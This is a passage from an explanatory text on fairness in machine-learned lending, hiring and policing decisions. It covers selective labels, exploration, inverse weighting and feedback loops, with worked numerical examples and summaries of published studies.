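With a fixed cut-off, π(x) is zero for applicants below it, so they are missing from the data however many apply. A rule that wrongly rejects them can therefore look as good on the data as the best rule (Proposition 1).

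Retraining doesn't necessarily fix a rule that starts out too strict. Kilbertus and colleagues call an update "non-exploring" if the new rule accepts nobody whom the old rule would have rejected. A lender that starts out too strict and makes only non-exploring updates can never reach the best rule. If the update in round t has at most a probability δₜ of not being non-exploring, the chance that the lender still lacks the best rule after T rounds is greater than 1 minus the sum of the δₜ (Proposition 2). Some common methods, such as boosted decision trees, change a rule only when it makes errors on the training data, so they stop exploring once they fit the accepted applicants perfectly.

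Many lenders use models that don't meet this condition. Logistic regression, for instance, fits a smooth curve to the accepted applicants and extends it to scores the lender has no outcomes for. The lender can then lower the cut-off without any exploration, but the new cut-off is only as reliable as the extrapolation.

Kilbertus and colleagues simulated loan applicants based on FICO credit scores, 80% of them white and 20% black. A new bank needed a 70% repayment rate. It first lent to everyone above a cautious cutoff score, then fitted a logistic regression to the repayment outcomes and used that for all later decisions. When the cutoff was 650 or higher, the resulting rule was close to useless. The simulation drew 10,000 scores for each cutoff, so a shortage of data was not the cause. These rules satisfied demographic parity, so a bank that checked only that would not have noticed the problem.

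Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) give a more extreme example in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*, a paper on models that change the population they make predictions about. Every applicant would repay. The only recorded feature is −1 for 90% of them and +1 for the rest. The model multiplies this feature by a non-negative weight and accepts anyone whose result is zero or more.

If the lender could learn from everyone's outcomes, it would set the weight to zero and give everyone a loan. But a lender that starts with any positive weight accepts only the +1 applicants, sees all of them repay, and raises the weight to its maximum. From then on, however often it retrains, it rejects nine in ten applicants, all of them creditworthy. This model is artificially rigid, and a real lender's could adjust more, but the example shows that retraining on accepted applicants can lead to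 the available model furthest from the right one, even when the population never changes.

### What some randomness makes possible

Kilbertus and colleagues call a rule exploring if it gives every kind of applicant some chance of acceptance. With data from such a rule, a lender can get as close as it likes to the best possible result (Proposition 4). The proof uses a rule that accepts everyone the best rule would accept, plus one in n of the others. As n grows, the cost of those extra loans shrinks towards zero. The lender needn't choose the extra applicants at random, since accepting every n-th applicant would also work.

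They tried two exploring rules. The logistic rule makes the chance of a loan rise smoothly with the model's score, so it sometimes rejects even strong applicants. The semi-logistic rule accepts everyone at or above the cut-off and randomises only below it, which seems easier to defend to a customer whom the bank expects to repay.

In two simulated populations, the exploring rules earned more than fixed cut-offs. In the first, the fixed cut-off stayed at the wrong score even though the chance of repayment rose steadily with the score. It also produced a larger gap in selection rates between the groups than the best rule would have. In the second, creditworthy applicants fell into two separate ranges of scores, and lending with a fixed cut-off never revealed the lower range. The more profitable rules had larger gaps in this population, so exploration doesn't always bring selection rates closer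 together.

Kilbertus and colleagues also used the Compas data on defendants in Broward County, Florida, where the decision is whether to release someone and the outcome is rearrest. Fixed cut-offs did slightly better at first, but by round 100 of 200 the exploring rules were ahead in total. The exploring rules also had smaller gaps in release rates throughout. They treated recorded rearrests as the truth in this experiment, although they acknowledge that the data probably suffer from selective labels themselves.

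Lee and colleagues point out that the randomised rules took until round 50 to overtake the fixed one. For a lender that updates its model once a quarter, that is more than 12 years, and a real institution might not wait that long. Randomised decisions may also be unlawful in some fields.

### Weighting the outcomes of rarely accepted people

Data from a rule that explores still over-represent the people the rule favours. Suppose the three-band lender accepts all 400 of B's high-band applicants and explores by accepting 30 of the 300 in the middle band, and that the labels are accurate. Of these 430 people, 381 (88.6%) repay, whereas 81.4% would repay if the lender accepted everyone in both bands.

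Inverse propensity weighting corrects for this by counting each accepted applicant as 1/π(x) people. A middle-band applicant had a one in ten chance of a loan, so each of the 30 counts as ten people, and the 21 who repaid count as 210. The weighted rate is (360 + 210) / 700, which is 81.4%. Kilbertus and colleagues use the same weights to estimate what a new rule would earn. They sum (y − c)/π(x) over the accepted applicants whom the new rule would also accept. Here y is 1 for a repaid loan and 0 for a default, and c is the repayment rate at which the lender breaks even (60% in the three-band example).

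The method is correct on average, but its estimate can be far off in any one round. With 30 exploratory loans, the estimated number of repayers in the middle band has a standard deviation of about 25 around the true 210. With only three such loans, each would count as a hundred people and the standard deviation would be about 79. A single default could then change the estimated repayment rate by 33 percentage points. Less exploration makes the weighted estimates less reliable, and if the lender rejects everyone below a fixed cut-off, π(x) is zero for those applicants and their weights are undefined.

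Rateike and colleagues argue that this makes learning unstable. Whether an applicant gets a loan may depend on the random numbers used to start training or on the round in which they apply.

### Learning from the applicants who were rejected

An institution has no outcome for a rejected applicant, but it still has the application. FairAll, a method by Rateike and colleagues, uses these applications to train a variational autoencoder, a neural network that compresses each record into a few numbers and learns to reconstruct the record from them. The network receives the applicant's group separately, so the compressed version can leave out group differences.

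Before making any decisions, FairAll trains its network on data from a large group of people whose outcomes are unknown, such as everyone who finished secondary school in a given year, whether or not they applied. Then, in each round, it makes randomised decisions, retrains the network on accepted and rejected applicants together, and updates the decision rule. The network can learn from rejected applicants' data because it is trained to reconstruct what the institution gained from each person, which is zero for anyone it rejected. Only the part of the model that predicts success still needs inverse weights.

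Rateike and colleagues ran 200 rounds on three real datasets, starting with a strict rule that accepted roughly 10–18% of applicants. They compared FairAll with Kilbertus and colleagues' method, with and without a penalty for unequal selection rates, and with a version of FairAll that ignored rejected applicants after the first phase. The table shows the average return per 100 applicants during learning, followed by a slash and the gap in selection rates in percentage points.

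| Method | Compas | Credit | Use of healthcare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse weighting, no fairness penalty | 4.6 / 14.6 | 20.4 / 10.8 | 7.6 / 19.1 |
| Inverse weighting, fairness penalty | 3.6 / 10.8 | 19.4 / 10.2 | 6.8 / 11.0 |
| FairAll without rejected applicants | 2.3 / 10.7 | 16.3 / 10.0 | 5.6 / 10.3 |
| FairAll | 6.2 / 10.4 | 20.3 / 8.2 | 8.0 / 10.1 |

FairAll's main benefit over inverse weighting with a fairness penalty is higher returns. Its gaps are only slightly smaller, and on Compas the difference is well within the variation between runs. Its decisions were also somewhat steadier. Over the last 75 rounds on Compas, the standard deviation of the selection gap was 1.0 percentage points for FairAll and 1.8 for inverse weighting with the penalty, though these figures also differed a lot from run to run.

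On artificial data, where each student's real potential was known, FairAll seemed to do worse than the method with no fairness penalty when success was measured by biased grades. The two did about equally well when success was measured by real potential. A university that relied on recorded grades would therefore have seen a drop in performance that wasn't real. This conclusion depends on the assumption, discussed earlier, that potential is equally distributed across groups. If a difference in the records is real, FairAll will still remove it as if it were an error.

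Valdrighi and colleagues use rejected applications without making that assumption. They give each rejected applicant a range of possible repayment probabilities and train the model against the worst case in that range. To find the range, they use the repayment rates of similar people who got loans and assume a limit on how quickly the repayment probability can change with an applicant's features.

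They tested this on a simulated lender that used FICO scores and whose decisions also changed applicants' scores, over 400 rounds of 100,000 applicants each. The average range for rejected applicants narrowed to between 16% and 24%. Of the methods they compared, this one came closest to a model trained on everyone's outcomes. Reusing data from earlier rounds hardly helped. A doubly robust estimator, which combines inverse weights with a predictive model, was very inaccurate, probably because it requires everyone to have some chance of acceptance. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) also predicts the missing outcomes and allows for uncertainty in them, and its results came close to those with full information in three partly simulated settings.

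The limit is hard to choose. Suppose the three-band lender assumes that repayment rates in neighbouring bands differ by at most 25 percentage points. Once it has enough accurate records to estimate that B's high band repays at 90%, it can correctly conclude that the middle band repays at 65% or better, and start lending to it. But the same assumption implies that the low band repays at 45% or better, when the true rate is 30%, and the records of accepted applicants would not reveal the mistake.

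Valdrighi and colleagues acknowledge that a lender with a fixed cut-off can't work out the limit from accepted applicants alone. In their simulation, setting it 50% too high or too low made no visible difference to the model's losses. But when they estimated it from data, they used a small group of randomly accepted applicants, so even this method may need a little exploration.

### Exploring only near the cut-off

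Exploration is most expensive among applicants who are very unlikely to repay. In *Adaptive bounded exploration and intermediate actions for data debiasing*, Yang, Liu and Naghizadeh (2025) therefore add a floor, below which the lender never explores. Their lender starts with a wrong idea of how scores are distributed among qualified and unqualified applicants, and corrects it as follows:

1. It sets the cut-off using its current estimates, and picks a reference score that describes the unqualified group, such as the group's median.
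2. It places the floor so that, if the estimates are right, half of the unqualified applicants between the floor and the cut-off will score below the reference score and half above.
3. It accepts everyone above the cut-off and, with a small probability ε, applicants between the floor and the cut-off.
4. It checks how the unqualified people it accepted in that range actually scored. If more than half were above the reference score, the estimate was too low, and the lender raises it.

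The lender updates its estimate of the qualified group in a similar way, starting with everyone it accepted above the floor. People above the cut-off would be overrepresented in that sample, so the lender keeps each person above the cut-off only with probability ε. This corrects the imbalance as inverse weighting would, but by discarding common cases instead of giving rare ones more weight.

Yang and colleagues prove that a lender that never explores eventually overestimates both groups' scores, because it sees only the high ones. With either bounded exploration or exploration at every score, the estimates converge to the true values. The proof assumes that each distribution has a single peak and one unknown parameter, that the cut-off always lies between the two groups' reference scores, and that outcomes are recorded correctly.

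In their simulations, exploring at every score corrected the estimates faster and led to fewer wrong decisions overall than exploring only above the floor. Bounded exploration did better when they gave more weight to mistakes further from the cut-off, which is reasonable if those loans lose the most money.

One experiment on the Adult census data began with a biased estimate from 2.5% of the records and added the rest one by one. The data contained only 1,080 non-white people with incomes above $50,000, and the estimate for that group was still wrong after all the records had been used. Adding simulated records eventually corrected it. Even when a method is certain to correct its estimates eventually, the correction is likely to take longest for small groups.

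A fairness rule can slow the process further. If the rule lowers a group's cut-off, more of its members get loans straight away, but the range between the floor and the cut-off narrows. The lender then takes longer to collect the observations it needs (Proposition 1 in their paper).

Yang and colleagues also consider cheaper ways to explore, such as offering a small loan before a large one or an internship before a permanent job. But some people who would default on a large loan will repay a small one, and the lender will record them as qualified. In a two-stage model, they prove that small loans correct the lender's cut-off more slowly than full loans but can cost less overall. They also give a condition under which small loans are sure to be cheaper. If bad large loans are the lender's main expense, this condition can hold only when fewer people apply in the second stage than in the first,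 because an accurate cut-off is worth more when more applicants are still to come. Experiments on the Adult and FICO data showed the same trade-off between speed and cost.

Small loans introduce another label error, this time in the applicants' favour. Suppose the three-band lender explores with small loans, and half of the people who would default on a full loan repay a small one. B's middle band then appears to repay at 85% instead of 70%, which still leads to the right decision. But the low band appears to repay at 65% instead of 30%. A lender that relied on that figure would start making full loans to the low band and discover the error when borrowers defaulted.

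## When does the gap grow, settle or shrink?

An uncorrected error can leave the gap between two groups unchanged. The gap grows only if one round's gap creates further error in the next. The strength of this effect, called loop gain, is the amount that each unit of gap in one round adds to the gap in the next.

### Loop gain in the three-band example

In the earlier case, the credit bureau places a share m of B's high-band and middle-band applicants one band too low, where m is initially a quarter. The lender rejects the misplaced middle-band applicants, who number 300m of B's 1,000, so its rejection rate is 0.3m higher for B than for A. This gap is initially 7.5 percentage points.

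People without loans can't build up a record of repaying them, and a thin credit file can make a score too low. Suppose each extra percentage point of rejection raises m by k points in the next round, on top of the 25% that the bureau misplaces anyway:

next m = 0.25 + k × 0.3m, up to a maximum of 1

The loop gain is then 0.3k. This rule is invented, like the rest of the example, and real credit files may not follow it. The table shows its results for two values of k. A's FNR is 13.6% throughout.

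| Round | k = 2 (gain 0.6): share misplaced | B's FNR | k = 4 (gain 1.2): share misplaced | B's FNR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 21.6% | 25% | 21.6% |
| 2 | 40% | 26.4% | 55% | 31.1% |
| 3 | 49% | 29.2% | 91% | 42.6% |
| 4 | 54.4% | 30.9% | 100% | 45.5% |
| Long run | 62.5% | 33.5% | 100% | 45.5% |

With a gain of 0.6, each increase is 60% of the one before, so the total error settles at 0.25/(1 − 0.6) = 0.625, which is 2.5 times the original error. With a gain of 1.2, each increase is larger than the last, and the error grows until there is nobody left to misplace.

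The difference matters even more if the bureau fixes the original fault after the first round. With a gain of 0.6, the misplaced share falls to 15%, then 9%, then 5.4%, and the gap closes by itself. With a gain of 1.2, the share rises to 30%, then 36%, and reaches 100% after eight rounds despite the fix. The frozen errors in the previous section are the borderline case, with a gain of exactly one and no new error.

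### Patrols that produce their own crime records

The best-known runaway feedback loop comes from policing. In *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017) model a police officer who visits one of two districts each day. In the model, an urn holds one ball for each recorded incident, coloured by district. The officer draws a ball at random, puts it back and goes to that district. If the officer finds a crime there, another ball of the same colour goes into the urn.

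Even if crime is equally common in both districts, the share of patrols settles at a random level rather than at an equal split. The probability of each level depends on the starting balls. With one ball for each district at the start, every long-run split is equally likely.

If the crime rates differ even slightly, the result is worse. Suppose a visit to North finds a crime 10% of the time and a visit to South 11%. In the long run, the officer goes only to South, although the right share for South would be 11/21, or 52.4%. Each visit to South adds slightly more records on average, and those records bring more visits. The odds that the next record comes from South are always 1.1 times South's current odds in the urn, so its share keeps rising.

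Each record in this model is correct, but the number of recorded incidents depends on where the police went as well as on how much crime occurred. Treating that number as a measure of crime is an error, and it is label bias in the sense used here. Selective data turn this bias into a feedback loop.

Residents also report crimes, and their reports don't depend on where the officer is. If reports and discoveries count equally, and both occur at the true crime rates, South's long-run share x satisfies

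x = λₛ(1 + x) / [λₛ(1 + x) + λₙ(2 − x)]

where λₛ and λₙ are the crime rates in South and North. With rates of 11% and 10%, x is 53.6%, close to the correct 52.4%. Near an even split, an extra percentage point of patrols raises South's share of new records by only about a third of a point, so the loop settles. But with rates of 30% and 10%, South gets 82% of patrols when it should get 75%. As Ensign and colleagues point out, the distortion is largest when districts differ, which is also when a forecast would be most useful.

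The proposed correction is to discard some of the discovered incidents. If the officer goes to South 90% of the time, the department drops 90% of the incidents discovered there and 10% of those discovered in North. The number of incidents left in each district is then proportional to its crime rate. This has the same effect as the inverse weights in the previous section. The department keeps all reported incidents, because patrols didn't produce them.

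Ensign and colleagues tested this with estimates of drug use in Oakland, California. In one comparison, the district with the most recorded incidents should have received 56.7% of patrols. The uncorrected urn, which used only discovered incidents, moved towards allocating all patrols to that district, while the corrected urn moved towards the right share. They also simulated PredPol, a commercial forecasting program. Its allocations varied greatly between runs, and with corrected inputs they fluctuated around the right level.

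All these results assume that officers and residents record crime at its true rate everywhere. If officers overlook more offences in one district, or residents there report fewer, the correction removes the effect of the patrols, but the estimated crime rates are still wrong. Ensign and colleagues acknowledge that their solution may not work in that case.

### Repeated risk scores

*Feedback Effects in Repeat-Use Criminal Risk Assessments* (Laufer, 2020) applies a similar urn to one person whom courts assess repeatedly. The urn starts with one "high risk" ball and one "low risk" ball. Each assessment draws a ball, then puts it back with another of the same kind. Someone classed as high risk the first time has a two-in-three chance of the same result the second time, and after two such results the chance of a third is three in four. This reflects real assessments, in which tools use criminal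 history to predict risk and a harsh decision can cost someone a job and make further offences more likely.

How far people's risks diverge depends on the weight of each assessment. Suppose everyone starts at 50%. If each assessment adds a tenth of a ball, about two thirds of people end up with a risk between 39% and 61%. If each adds ten balls, about four in five end up below 10% or above 90%. A validation study that follows people for a year or two after a single assessment would miss this divergence.

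In Laufer's urn model, a person's expected risk after an assessment equals their risk before it, so the gap between groups has a gain of exactly one. If one group starts at an average of 50% and another at 52%, the averages stay two points apart however many assessments follow. Laufer concludes that even a tiny bias can grow into visible differences between groups, but the plots show only that identical individuals drift apart.

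The gap grows in this model only if the bias recurs. Suppose both groups start at 50%, but every assessment is two percentage points more likely to class a member of the second group as high risk than the urn implies. With the original one-ball weights, the second group's average risk is about 3 points higher after ten assessments and about 7 points higher after a hundred. The bias compounds slowly because each new assessment has less effect than the one before.

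### How a recording error becomes a real difference

So far the decisions have changed what the institution records. They can also change the applicants. Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, study a lender whose borrowers' credit scores rise after repayment and fall after default. If ρ(x) is the probability that someone with score x repays, a loan changes that person's score on average by

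Δ(x) = c₊ρ(x) + c₋(1 − ρ(x))

where c₊ is the gain after repayment and c₋, a negative number, is the loss after default. In their model, rejection leaves the score unchanged on average.

Suppose a repaid loan adds 75 points and a default takes away 150. In the three-band example, a loan then raises a borrower's score by an average of 52.5 points in the high band and 7.5 in the middle band, and lowers it by an average of 82.5 in the low band. The table gives the average change over all 1,000 applicants in a group.

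| The lender accepts | Share accepted | Average change in the group's score |
|---|---|---|
| High band only | 40% | +21.0 |
| High and middle bands | 70% | +23.25 |
| Everyone | 100% | −1.5 |

Liu and colleagues call the relationship between a group's acceptance rate and its average change in score the outcome curve. The average change rises as the lender accepts more people, peaks and then falls. The group misses possible improvement when the lender makes too few loans, and defaults damage its members' scores when the lender makes too many.

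If false labels lead the lender to reject B's middle band, B's average score rises by 21 points while A's rises by 23.25, so the gap widens by 2.25 points in one round. If the labels are right but the bureau misplaces a quarter of B's applicants, the gap widens by only about 0.6 points. In both cases the recording error has become historical bias, because B started out as creditworthy as A and is now less creditworthy on average. A later check of the records would correctly find this difference.

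Liu and colleagues also prove that if a lender's scores for a disadvantaged group are too low, it accepts fewer of that group than it would with accurate scores. This holds whether the lender only maximises profit or must also satisfy demographic parity. It also holds under equal opportunity if the errors lower the estimated share of qualified applicants whom the lender accepts. Because the lender starts with too few loans to the group, a fairness rule has more room to help before the group passes the peak of the outcome curve.

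But a fairness rule can still go past the peak. Liu and colleagues show that demographic parity and equal opportunity can each raise or lower the disadvantaged group's average score, depending on the score distributions and group sizes. Maximising profit alone never lowers the average if every loan that is profitable for the lender also raises the borrower's expected score. The example doesn't quite meet this condition, because the lender breaks even at 60% repayment but, with these score changes, a borrower breaks even at 67%. Lending to a band that repaid at 63% would be profitable but would lower the band's average score.

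The model covers one step. Extending it to many rounds requires assuming that score changes stay the same size, and Liu and colleagues note that over longer periods, changes in the wider economy might matter more than the lender's decisions.

### Gaps that persist without any error

A gap can also persist when the lender has the same error rate in every group. *Unintended Selection*, by Raab and Liu, models people who decide whether to become qualified by copying what seems to work for others in their own group. The groups differ only in the share of members who start out qualified. The lender doesn't use group membership, applies one cut-off to everybody, and retrains on the whole population each round.

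Let s be the share of a group that is qualified, and let W₁ and W₀ be the average success of qualified and unqualified people. Copying changes the odds of being qualified as follows:

next s/(1 − s) = s/(1 − s) × W₁/W₀

Since everyone faces the same cut-off, W₁/W₀ is the same in every group, so the odds in each group change by the same factor and the ratio between the groups' odds stays constant. As more people overall become qualified, the lender relaxes its cut-off. Eventually qualifying brings no advantage over not qualifying, and copying no longer changes the odds.

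Suppose two equally large groups start with 40% and 10% of their members qualified, and the advantage disappears once half of the population is qualified. The groups settle at 71% and 29%. The ratio of their odds is still six to one, but the gap has grown from 30 percentage points to 42. From other starting points the gap can narrow, but it can't reach zero while this process continues.

This loop carries historical bias forward. The lender's false negative and false positive rates are each always equal across the groups, so an audit of error rates would not reveal a problem, even though the gap in selection rates remains.

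In one set of simulations by Raab and Liu, demographic parity also left a lasting gap in qualification. Separate profit-maximising cut-offs closed the gap, because each group moved towards the same level on its own, but the groups' error rates were no longer equal. These results depend heavily on the groups being isolated, which Raab and Liu call their weakest assumption. They expect that even a little copying between groups would close the gap under a single cut-off. Few real groups are that isolated, so the model probably overstates how permanent such gaps are.

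### Groups that become harder to assess

The extra-noise form of proxy measurement bias has its own feedback loop. An employer learns from its recent hires which of a group's applicants do well. In Baek and Makhdoumi's *The Feedback Loop of Statistical Discrimination*, an employer that hires fewer people from a group therefore assesses that group's next applicants less accurately.

Applicants' skill has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The employer sees skill plus noise with variance σ², shrinks each score towards the average to allow for the noise, and hires everyone whose estimated skill is above a bar τ. Its hiring rate q and the next round's noise are

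q = 1 − Φ(τ√(1 + σ²)) and next σ² = 1/(Pq)ᵇ

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, P is the size of the group and b sets how quickly more hires reduce the noise. Baek and Makhdoumi illustrate the model with τ = 1, P = 12 and b = 1. With those values, an employer with perfect information would hire 15.9% of applicants.

In one example, two groups have the same skills, but the noise variance is 1.9 for the first and 2.1 for the second. The employer initially hires 4.4% of the first group and 3.9% of the second. The first group's hiring rate then climbs to 6.7% and stays there, while the second group's falls, slowly at first, and is practically zero after about a dozen rounds. The threshold between the two outcomes is a variance of about 1.99. The loop gain is about 1.2 near that threshold and 0.8 near the level where the first group settles, so the same employer can have a stable loop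 for one group and a runaway loop for another.

Baek and Makhdoumi prove that this model has at most two stable outcomes, no hiring and one positive hiring rate. Smaller groups need more accurate assessments to avoid the no-hiring outcome, and those that avoid it still settle at a lower rate. A temporary intervention has a lasting effect only if it brings the noise below the threshold, and the effect of a milder one fades however long it is kept up. One round of hiring at the rate of a group that has already settled is enough, provided that a stable positive rate exists for the smaller group.

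They also simulated an employer that uses regression on ten features to choose among 5,000 applicants a round, with a target hiring rate of 30%. After 100 rounds, the hiring rate in each run was either zero or between 20% and 25%. A larger initial dataset made a rate above zero more likely. Much of this came from the type of regression, which pulls its estimates towards zero when there are few data. An employer using a different method might not stop hiring altogether.

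The direction of the loop also depends on how selective the institution is. Shrinkage lowers a noisier group's selection rate when the bar is above the average, but raises it when the bar is below. A lender that accepts 70% of applicants may therefore accept more people from a noisier group, learn more about them and reduce the noise. The same happens if an employer with a high bar uses raw scores, as in the earlier example. Information from other groups also prevents the runaway outcome if it keeps the noise variance below the threshold.

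### People who stop applying

Rejection can also shrink the pool of applicants, as in the platform simulation by Pagan and colleagues. Baek and Makhdoumi cite a 2018 model by Hashimoto and colleagues in which people who experience many errors tend to leave. Repeatedly retraining to reduce the average error then widens the disparities, because the people who leave no longer count towards that average.

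Withdrawal can turn a stable loop into a runaway one. In the hiring example above, if the group shrinks from 12 to 11, its hiring rate can no longer settle at any level above zero. An employer that had been hiring steadily from the group would gradually stop, even though its hiring rule and the applicants' skills had not changed.

Departures can also make the recorded gap look smaller. The lender whose credit bureau misplaces a quarter of B's applicants rejects about 142 of B's 660 repayers. If half of those 142 stop applying and nothing else changes, B's FNR among the remaining applicants is 12.1%, lower than A's 13.6%. The gap seems to have closed, but all the people whom the lender wrongly rejected are still without loans.

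With false labels, withdrawal can help the people who stay. When the lender pools the two groups, fewer applications from B give B's wrong labels less influence on the pooled estimate, so the lender is less likely to reject the middle band. Whether withdrawal enlarges a disparity therefore depends on the kind of error and on whether the measure includes the people who left.

### Labels that the model writes itself

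A lender that fills in the missing outcomes of rejected applicants with its own model's predictions can make a mistake much harder to undo. After the clerks' errors, the old records for B's middle band show 168 repayments from 300 people. If the lender records another 300 rejected applicants as defaulters because the model rejected them, the estimated repayment rate falls from 56% to 28%. The FNR doesn't change at once, because the lender was already rejecting this band. But after this one round of invented defaults, the exploration described in the previous section takes 64 rounds on average to raise the estimate to 60%, instead of four.

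Recording the predicted probability does less damage. The estimate stays at 56%, but it now appears to be based on twice as many people, and exploration takes eight rounds. In many models, invented defaults in the middle band would also harm applicants with nearby scores, because a smooth curve fitted to those defaults predicts lower repayment at nearby scores too.

People can build the model's predictions into the labels without meaning to. Suppose managers see each employee's hiring score before they review the employee's performance, and give a rating halfway between the real performance and the score. If the model underrates one group by 10 points, the ratings underrate it by 5, and so does the next model. The gain is 0.5, so the error shrinks toward zero. If the managers also take 10 points off the group's ratings in every round, the error settles at 20 points, twice the amount they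 take off each time. The gain would reach one only if the ratings repeated the score, and the reviews would then contain no information that could correct the model.

### When a fairer rule also costs the lender less

If decisions change the population, a lender can also gain from approving people it would normally reject. In *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness*, Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) ask when a fairer rule ends up at least as good for the lender. They give fairness a weight between 0 and 1 in the lender's objective and find the best rule for today's applicants at each weight. They then let each rule change people's scores and compare the rules again on the resulting populations.

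The argument depends on applicants at the lender's break-even point, which is a 60% chance of repaying in the three-band example. Suppose borrowers who repay come back with a 70% chance of repaying again. A second loan to them earns, on average, a quarter of what a repaid loan earns. Those who default come back with lower scores, and the lender turns them away at no cost. Later profit therefore adds 0.6 × 0.25, or 15% of a repaid loan's earnings, to the value of the first loan.

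If the lender counts that second loan, it can afford to accept anyone whose chance of repaying is above about 55%. That would include B's middle band, whose chance is wrongly estimated at 56%, so a more patient lender would make the loans that reveal the error.

How the lender pursues fairness matters. One version, named after the philosopher John Rawls, minimises the cost to the worse-off group and never lowers anyone's acceptance rate. Suppose disadvantaged applicants are cheaper for the lender to serve after it lends to them at the break-even point than after it rejects them. Valdrighi and colleagues prove that, under this version, a lender giving fairness little or no weight could then switch to a fairer rule that does at least as well on both the lender's loss and fairness, and strictly better on one. The condition holds whenever repayment raises scores, provided the lender counts only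 the gains and losses on loans it makes.

The other version minimises the difference between the groups. It can do this by rejecting more people from the advantaged group, and the lender may lose more by rejecting them than it gains elsewhere.

They tested this on the FICO scores of white and Black applicants. A default cost the lender five times what a repaid loan earned, and it lowered the applicant's score by 150 points, three times as much as a rejection did. Under the Rawlsian version, the lender did best by lowering its cut-off for Black applicants from about 655, and by lowering it further when repayment raised scores more.

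| Points gained by repaying | Fairness weights that a fairer rule beat | Cut-off for Black applicants at the first weight not beaten |
|---|---|---|
| 37.5 | Below 0.09 | About 620 |
| 75 | Below 0.19 | About 580 |
| 150 | Below 0.27 | About 550 |

The cut-off for white applicants didn't change. When the lender instead minimised the difference between the groups, and repayment earned 75 points, its cut-off for white applicants rose from around 600 to 700 as the fairness weight approached 0.4. White applicants were the majority, so the extra rejections outweighed the gains, and the lender's loss was lowest when it gave fairness no weight.

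Valdrighi and colleagues warn that a gain for the lender doesn't prove that borrowers are better off. In one test, repayment didn't raise scores, while default still lowered them by 150 points. They measured the lender's loss by accuracy, which also counts rejecting someone who would have repaid as an error. As the weight on fairness rose, the lender approved more Black applicants who were likely to default. Their scores fell, and the lender's accuracy improved because it then correctly rejected more applicants who had become less creditworthy. When the loss counted only loans that were made, the lender had no such gain.

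A group's false negative rate (FNR) can fall because rejection has damaged people's prospects so much that some who would have repaid a loan no longer would. Rejecting them again then doesn't count as a false negative. A falling FNR is therefore an improvement only if the number of qualified people hasn't also fallen.

The results cover a single update of the population, so they don't show whether the advantage lasts over many rounds. They also assume that repayments are recorded correctly. If clerks keep recording repaid loans as defaults, the borrowers' scores fall instead of rising, and the future profit that justified the extra loans may not appear.

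### Conditions for growth

| Mechanism | Bias it carries | When the gap grows |
|---|---|---|
| Rejection thins credit files (invented example) | Proxy measurement bias | One point of extra rejection leads to more than one further point in the next round |
| Patrols produce crime records (Ensign and colleagues) | Label bias | Crime rates differ and only discovered incidents count; with reported incidents, the gap settles but is too wide |
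| Past risk scores affect later ones (Laufer) | Proxy measurement bias | The bias recurs at each assessment; a single initial bias leaves the average gap unchanged |
| Loans change real creditworthiness (Liu and colleagues) | Either bias, which becomes historical bias | The lender wrongly rejects people whose scores a loan would have raised on average |
| People copy others in their own group (Raab and Liu) | Historical bias | The groups are isolated and face one cut-off; the gap persists, and widens from some starting points |
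| Fewer hires make assessment noisier (Baek and Makhdoumi) | Proxy measurement bias (extra noise) | The bar is above the average, the employer shrinks noisy scores, and the noise starts above the threshold |
| Rejected people stop applying | Representation bias | The group becomes too small for the institution to assess its members well |
| The model writes its own labels | Label bias | The lender records rejected applicants as defaulters and its model applies those records to similar applicants |

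## What happens when both biases run through the same lending simulation?

Lee and colleagues model label bias, proxy measurement bias and real group differences in one lending simulation, and compare five ways of choosing borrowers. They create all the applicants in advance, so the lender's decisions can change only its training data, not who applies or how creditworthy people are. The simulation can therefore show whether a lender that learns from its own borrowers corrects each bias, but not how disparities grow when lending changes the applicants themselves.

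### How the simulation creates applicants

The applicants come from the generator that Baumann and colleagues published in 2023. Each applicant has a group marker G, which is 1 in the group that the biases affect and 0 in the other. (The original letter is A, which would clash with group A in the three-band example.) R is income, Q is a numbered city district, and S is a hidden score that decides whether the applicant repays. The h terms create real differences between the groups, and the m terms create errors in the records:

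- Income: R = N₁ − h_R G
- District: Q is a binomial number from 0 to K, with probability 1/(1 + exp(α_RQ R − h_Q G))
- Hidden score: S = α_R R − α_Q Q − h_Y G + N₂
- True outcome: the applicant repays if S > c
- Recorded income: R̃ = R − m_R G + N₃
- Recorded outcome: "repaid" if S − m_Y G + N₄ > c

Each random term N follows a gamma distribution for income and a normal distribution for the other variables. In the 2023 experiments, income averages 6, α_R is 1, α_Q is 2, K is 3 and α_RQ is 0. With these values and no bias, S has a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 5.

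The table is for someone in the affected group who has an income of 6 and lives in district 1. It leaves out the noise, holds c at 3 and applies one bias at a time, with a strength of 2.

| Setting | Income on file | Hidden score | What the applicant does | Recorded outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No bias | 6 | 4 | Repays | Repaid |
| Real difference in income (h_R) | 4 | 2 | Defaults | Defaulted |
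| Real difference in repayment (h_Y) | 6 | 2 | Defaults | Defaulted |
| Label bias (m_Y) | 6 | 4 | Repays | Defaulted |
| Proxy measurement bias (m_R) | 4 | 4 | Repays | Repaid |

The lender's file looks the same whether two applicants really differ in repayment or label bias has recorded one applicant's repayment as a default. Only the person who wrote the simulation knows whether that applicant repaid.

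### Results from a single round

Baumann and colleagues generated 100,000 applicants for each setting, trained a random forest (a model that averages many decision trees) on two thirds of them and tested it on the rest. Without bias, the model accepted 43% of each group, with an FNR of 18% and an FPR of 11%. These rates imply that about 45% of applicants would repay. The table shows the results with each bias, measured against true repayment.

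| Bias | Model that uses group membership | Model that ignores it | Equal selection rates enforced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real difference in income | Gaps on every measure | Same gaps | Accuracy falls and some other gaps grow |
| Real difference in repayment | Gaps on every measure | Equal selection rates | Accuracy falls and some other gaps grow |
| Label bias | Gaps on every measure, lower accuracy | No gaps | No gaps |
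| Proxy measurement bias | No gaps, slightly lower accuracy | Gaps on every measure, still lower accuracy | No gaps |

As with the pooled three-band lender, ignoring group membership kept label bias from causing gaps, because income and district did not predict an applicant's group. But ignoring group membership made proxy measurement bias worse.

Enforcing equal selection rates corrected label bias only because the error was a uniform shift. In another experiment in *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning*, clerks were too strict with women on below-median incomes and too lenient with women on higher incomes. A model that ignored group membership still had no gaps. Enforcing equal selection rates equalised selection but hardly changed the gaps in error rates.

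### The lender and its five methods

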